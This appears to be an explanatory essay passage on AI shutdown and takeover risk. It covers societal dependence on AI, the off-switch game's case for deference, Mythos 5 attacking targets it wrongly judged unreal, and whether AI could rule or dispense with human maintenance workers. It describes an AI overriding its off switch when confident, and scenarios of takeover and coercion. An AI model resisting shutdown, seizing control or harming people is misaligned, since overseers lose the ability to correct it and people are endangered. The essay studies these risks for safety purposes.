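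Dependence is a problem for less drastic shutdowns too. In Brown (2016), *Here's How We Can Stop Rogue A.I. From Imitating HAL 9000*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, says that Google's search algorithm never set out to make itself impossible to turn off, but "it's co-evolved to be that way." Google could switch it off but would face heavy financial and legal consequences. The skeptic can answer that people tolerate outages, and that customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for a while in 2026 without lasting disaster. But those customers had other models to use. Losing all of them at once would be far worse, and the harm would grow as people hand more work over to AI.

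Dependence on AI could even lead to the gradual loss of control that Tegmark described, without any emergency, because switching off the AI might never seem worth the disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts such a loss as permanent only once people have no realistic way to reverse it.

How much time people would have to intervene depends on what the AI is trying to do. Vermeer's greenhouse-gas scenario favors the skeptic because, as he noted in Scientific American, the AI would have to hide industrial production from international monitoring. That would give people many chances to stop it. A cyberattack could leave them only hours. OpenAI is aiming for fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases, which would save time but leave more of the judgment to software.

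If people fail to switch a system off at first, they can try again as long as it has not secured computers and allies of its own. So unplugging is a good answer to the agents of 2026, which people have been able to stop, but it gets weaker if AI becomes more capable and people wait until they can hardly do without it.

### A machine with a reason to accept the switch

Shutdown would be much easier if the machine did not resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The coffee robot described by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, disables a person because it knows exactly what it is supposed to achieve. The machine in this game aims to do whatever is best for its human but is unsure what that is.

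The machine is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*, which may be negative. If it acts without asking, the human gets *U*. If it switches itself off, the human gets 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. A rational human who knows *U* will allow the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger. The machine has to compare the averages:

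- acting at once: E[*U*]
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the human decide: E[max(*U*, 0)]

Letting a rational human decide is never worse than the alternatives, since max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* or 0. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. The machine therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

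The gain from waiting shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If it is completely sure, both are worth 10, since it learns nothing by asking.

Real people also make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* in the original example, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. For the machine that is 99 percent sure, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so *e* has to be below 0.01. In this example, the machine defers only if it estimates that the human's chance of being wrong is lower than its own, so a machine that is certain will override anyone who might make a mistake.

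Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for a machine whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, *π*′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is less certain and the human is better at telling good actions from bad ones. The second is the loss from the human overruling the machine at random.

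A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler turn it off. A much more capable AI might see adults in the same way. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because such a machine would be useless. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. If there were other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to people with limited rationality and proves that uncertainty is then necessary for the machine to leave the switch alone, though it may not be sufficient.

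The game also assumes that the machine's goal is the human's good. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that current training ensures this. In a simulated recreation of AISI's July exercise, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. This resembles the game's overconfident machine, which acts without asking. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Making such a system less certain about what people want would not help much, because it attacked even when it could give the right answer.

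## Whether AI can do without human upkeep

Even an AI that nobody could switch off would eventually fail if nobody maintained it. Its chips need electricity and cooling, and technicians have to replace broken parts. Ajeya Cotra traces the supply chain behind the data center back to specialized mines that yield very pure quartz. Manufacturers make silicon wafers from the quartz, chip factories use lithography machines to etch circuits into the wafers, and construction crews build the buildings and power stations the chips need. Truck drivers and ship crews move the goods between stages.

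Machines do a large part of this work but cannot yet do it alone. Cotra observes in a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. Tractors and harvesters have made farms far more productive, but they would stand idle if nobody could farm.

### What people do in a data center

*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered about 800 data center owners and operators. Of those who answered the question on outages, 47 percent had suffered one with a noticeable impact in the past three years. Power problems were the most common cause of the latest outage, at 56 percent. The survey does not count failures of the public grid, so these faults lay in equipment such as backup batteries, switches and generators. Of the operators who had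 an outage, 89 percent thought that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. An AI that managed data centers well might therefore prevent many failures, but somebody would still have to replace burnt-out equipment.

Operators replace their servers about every 41 months, often because better ones have come out, so the hardware would probably run longer than that if deliveries stopped.

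In the same survey, 53 percent of operators had trouble finding qualified candidates for this work, up from 46 percent a year earlier, and electricians were among the hardest to find. Some of the work has moved off site. IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers* reports that 11 percent of job postings for data center technicians and engineers in 2025 were remote, up from 6 percent in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71 percent of operators would let a well-trained AI analyze sensor data and alarms, but only 16 percent would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment.

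Robots are only beginning to do the repairs. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews what autonomous robots could do in February 2026. One of its test tasks, connecting the cables inside a desktop computer, is close to server repair. No robot had attempted the whole task, but some had plugged cables into exposed ports. One laboratory system did this without errors but took 27 seconds per connector. The battery maker CATL says that humanoid robots on its production line attach connectors on floppy cables at human speed, with 99 percent reliability.

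Most robots in the review were 3 to 10 times slower than people. Longer hours make up for some of this, since a robot that is four times slower but works 20 hours a day does five hours of human work. The larger problem was that robots trained on one task in one place rarely performed well on other tasks or in other places. This matters less in a data center than in a home, because an owner can design the racks to suit the robots, as warehouse owners already do. Server repair may therefore be one of the easier kinds of upkeep to automate, but repairing a damaged power line in a forest will be harder.

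### Two forecasts

Cotra uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems and machinery that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Ability alone is not enough to meet this standard. An AI that knew how to run power stations would not qualify if people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra accepts this requirement because she expects companies to automate the necessary work within a couple of years of being able to. In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

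The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will be able to do without human upkeep soon. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, which the magazine Asterisk published in June 2026, he put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He has written about robots for years and has seen them spread slowly even when they worked. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

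### Robot hands

Lee doubts that robots can handle objects as people do, since even picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the argument in detail in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles and takes four times as long.

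His main argument is about data. Machine learning mastered speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them in forms that preserved what people need. Nobody has done this for touch, and companies such as Tesla and Figure were planning to train robots largely on video of people using their hands. Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had said six months earlier that the problem was a few years away, according to Scientific American. (Huang's company sells chips for robots, and Brooks's sells warehouse robots on wheels.)

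Brooks pointed to 15 new household challenges from his colleague Benjie Holson that an eight-year-old could do and robots could not. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots used a key, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan with simple grippers and no force sensors. They used cameras to judge force from how the objects and the rubber on their fingers bent. Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

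Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52 percent on its tasks. A technician who failed at half of all repairs would be worse than no technician. Still, the result counts against Brooks's claim that vision would not be enough, at least for these tasks. It also bears on Cotra's answer to Lee, in which she suspects that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. A model without the earlier training on robot data failed every task, so better software evidently made the difference there. But two of the hardest tasks were impossible with any software because of the robot's gripper, which was, for example, too wide to fit inside a shirtsleeve.

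Lee conceded that good hands might not be essential. If robots were cheap and reliable, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Wear, repair and numbers

Durability is a harder problem to overcome. Lee contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. Cotra asked whether, once robots were good enough, one should simply extrapolate their production as people do for solar panels. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as factories expand, but said a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth making.

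Suppose that factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output every year, and that the goal is 100 million working robots. If robots never wear out, the factories reach the goal in year 14, when the total rises from about 82 million to 164 million. If each robot lasts only a week, the working fleet is a fifty-second of yearly output, so the factories have to make 5.2 billion robots a year. They reach that rate in year 20, six years later than if robots never wore out.

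| Illustration: when the working fleet reaches 100 million | Robots never wear out | Each robot lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Output doubles every year | Year 14 | Year 20 |
| Output doubles every two years | Year 25 | Year 39 |

If robot output doubled every year, terrible durability would delay AI's independence from human upkeep by only six years, because output would grow 64-fold in that time. But it would require far more materials. Replacing a fleet of 100 million robots every week would take about five billion new robots a year, whereas a fleet that lasted ten years would need only 10 million. Output would probably stop doubling long before it reached five billion robots a year.

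Actual production has already passed the illustration's starting point, though estimates differ on by how much. The lowest estimate for the first half of 2026 is 19,100 humanoids worldwide (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), while a Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone (China Economic Net, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432 percent in a year, and expects more than 750,000 a year by 2030 (Gasgoo, *IDC: AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). If output in 2026 is about 50,000, IDC's forecast implies that it will almost double every year. At that pace, manufacturers would produce 100 million durable robots by 2036, the year by which Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not.

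Few of these robots do useful physical work yet. More than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to figures from Counterpoint, another research firm, reported by DoNews (Yang, 2026). Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots in total. Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly, so by that test he should already have moved somewhat toward Cotra's view. But he also wanted to see progress on cost and repair, which shipment counts do not measure.

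### The last 1 percent and what nobody wrote down

Lee expects most automation to come from specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person to bring them parts or fix them. The remaining work is spread across many places, so if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine. Progress on the last few cases can also be slow. Waymo's driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly about ten years ago, and the company is still years from replacing most taxi drivers.

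Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the odd jobs that specialized machines leave undone. She thinks the automation of physical work will follow the same pattern as software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, but language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text.

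The number of people required could then fall quickly. Suppose keeping AI going takes 20 million bodies, human or robot. If robots make up 99 percent of them, 200,000 people are still needed, and at 99.99 percent, only 2,000 are. Lee's mine shows why the fall might stall. If 50,000 sites each need one person present around the clock, staffing them in four shifts takes 200,000 people, even if they spend most of their time waiting.

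Some of those people would be hard to replace because they have tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. In replies to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, he added that such knowledge is scattered across an industry in small pieces, and that a company's employees would get suspicious if a stranger asked them oddly specific questions.

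Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn it as people did, by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly and improving by trial and error. Lee wondered how profitable it would be, since replacing the staff saves their wages but may not make a factory run faster. Cotra answered that the chipmaker TSMC already cannot expand quickly enough for AI companies. Lee agreed that building more factories would be profitable, but suggested that a shortage of experts might be preventing it. If he is right, chipmakers have a strong reason to try to automate that expertise, though they may fail.

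Full self-sufficiency requires every step of production to work without people, and difficulty automating just one could delay it for years. This is a reason to expect it later than Cotra does. However, she envisions very intelligent systems directing laboratory research into tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, that would remove the need for both robot hands and chip factories. Lee thinks such a technology could take decades, though there is little evidence for either view.

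### Ruling people who still do the work

An AI that needs people for upkeep has a reason to keep them alive, but it could still rule them. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for essential physical work, much as human rulers rely on their subjects.

In the debate, Lee accepted part of this. He could imagine an AI making all of a society's high-level decisions and telling people with cameras and earpieces exactly what to do, a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he doubted that people would put up with it.

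Workers might refuse to maintain an AI that was openly taking over. But the work could also look like an ordinary job at a company whose managers had handed their decisions to software. People who understood what was happening would have real power, since they could strike or break things that an AI without robots could not repair. They would have to act together and accept some harm to themselves, because the power stations that supply data centers also supply homes and hospitals.

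How much power human workers have over an AI depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. An AI that needed that many would have to keep a whole society working, including everything those people need. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Two thousand workers would fit in a small town, where an AI could pay them well or watch them closely. But each would be harder to replace, so a small walkout could be fatal to the AI. Lee does not expect the number to fall that far. When Cotra proposed a thousand unskilled people directed by AI, he said it would take tens of millions.

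Lee also thinks that people would notice an AI building up its own forces. He writes in Understanding AI that large factories need permits, local officials want to meet whoever is in charge, and workers would realize they were assembling killer robots. This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but a weaker one against robots that companies build openly for profit and later put under an AI's control. Lee himself advises against giving AI control of weapons and key infrastructure, so human upkeep protects people only as long as they choose to keep doing it.

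The protection also fails if an AI wrongly believes that it no longer needs people. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are. The only conclusive test would be to do without them. Tacit knowledge makes a mistake more likely, because an AI that had read every manual would not know what they leave out. Capable models can be badly wrong about their own situation, as Mythos 5 was when it decided that its targets were not real people. An AI that wrongly concluded it could do without people could kill everyone and then stop working for lack of spare parts.

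Cotra wants somebody to map the whole chain, count the people it depends on and track the number over time. An accurate count would let people see their leverage shrinking. It would be just as useful to an AI, which might learn from it whether attacking people would still be suicidal.
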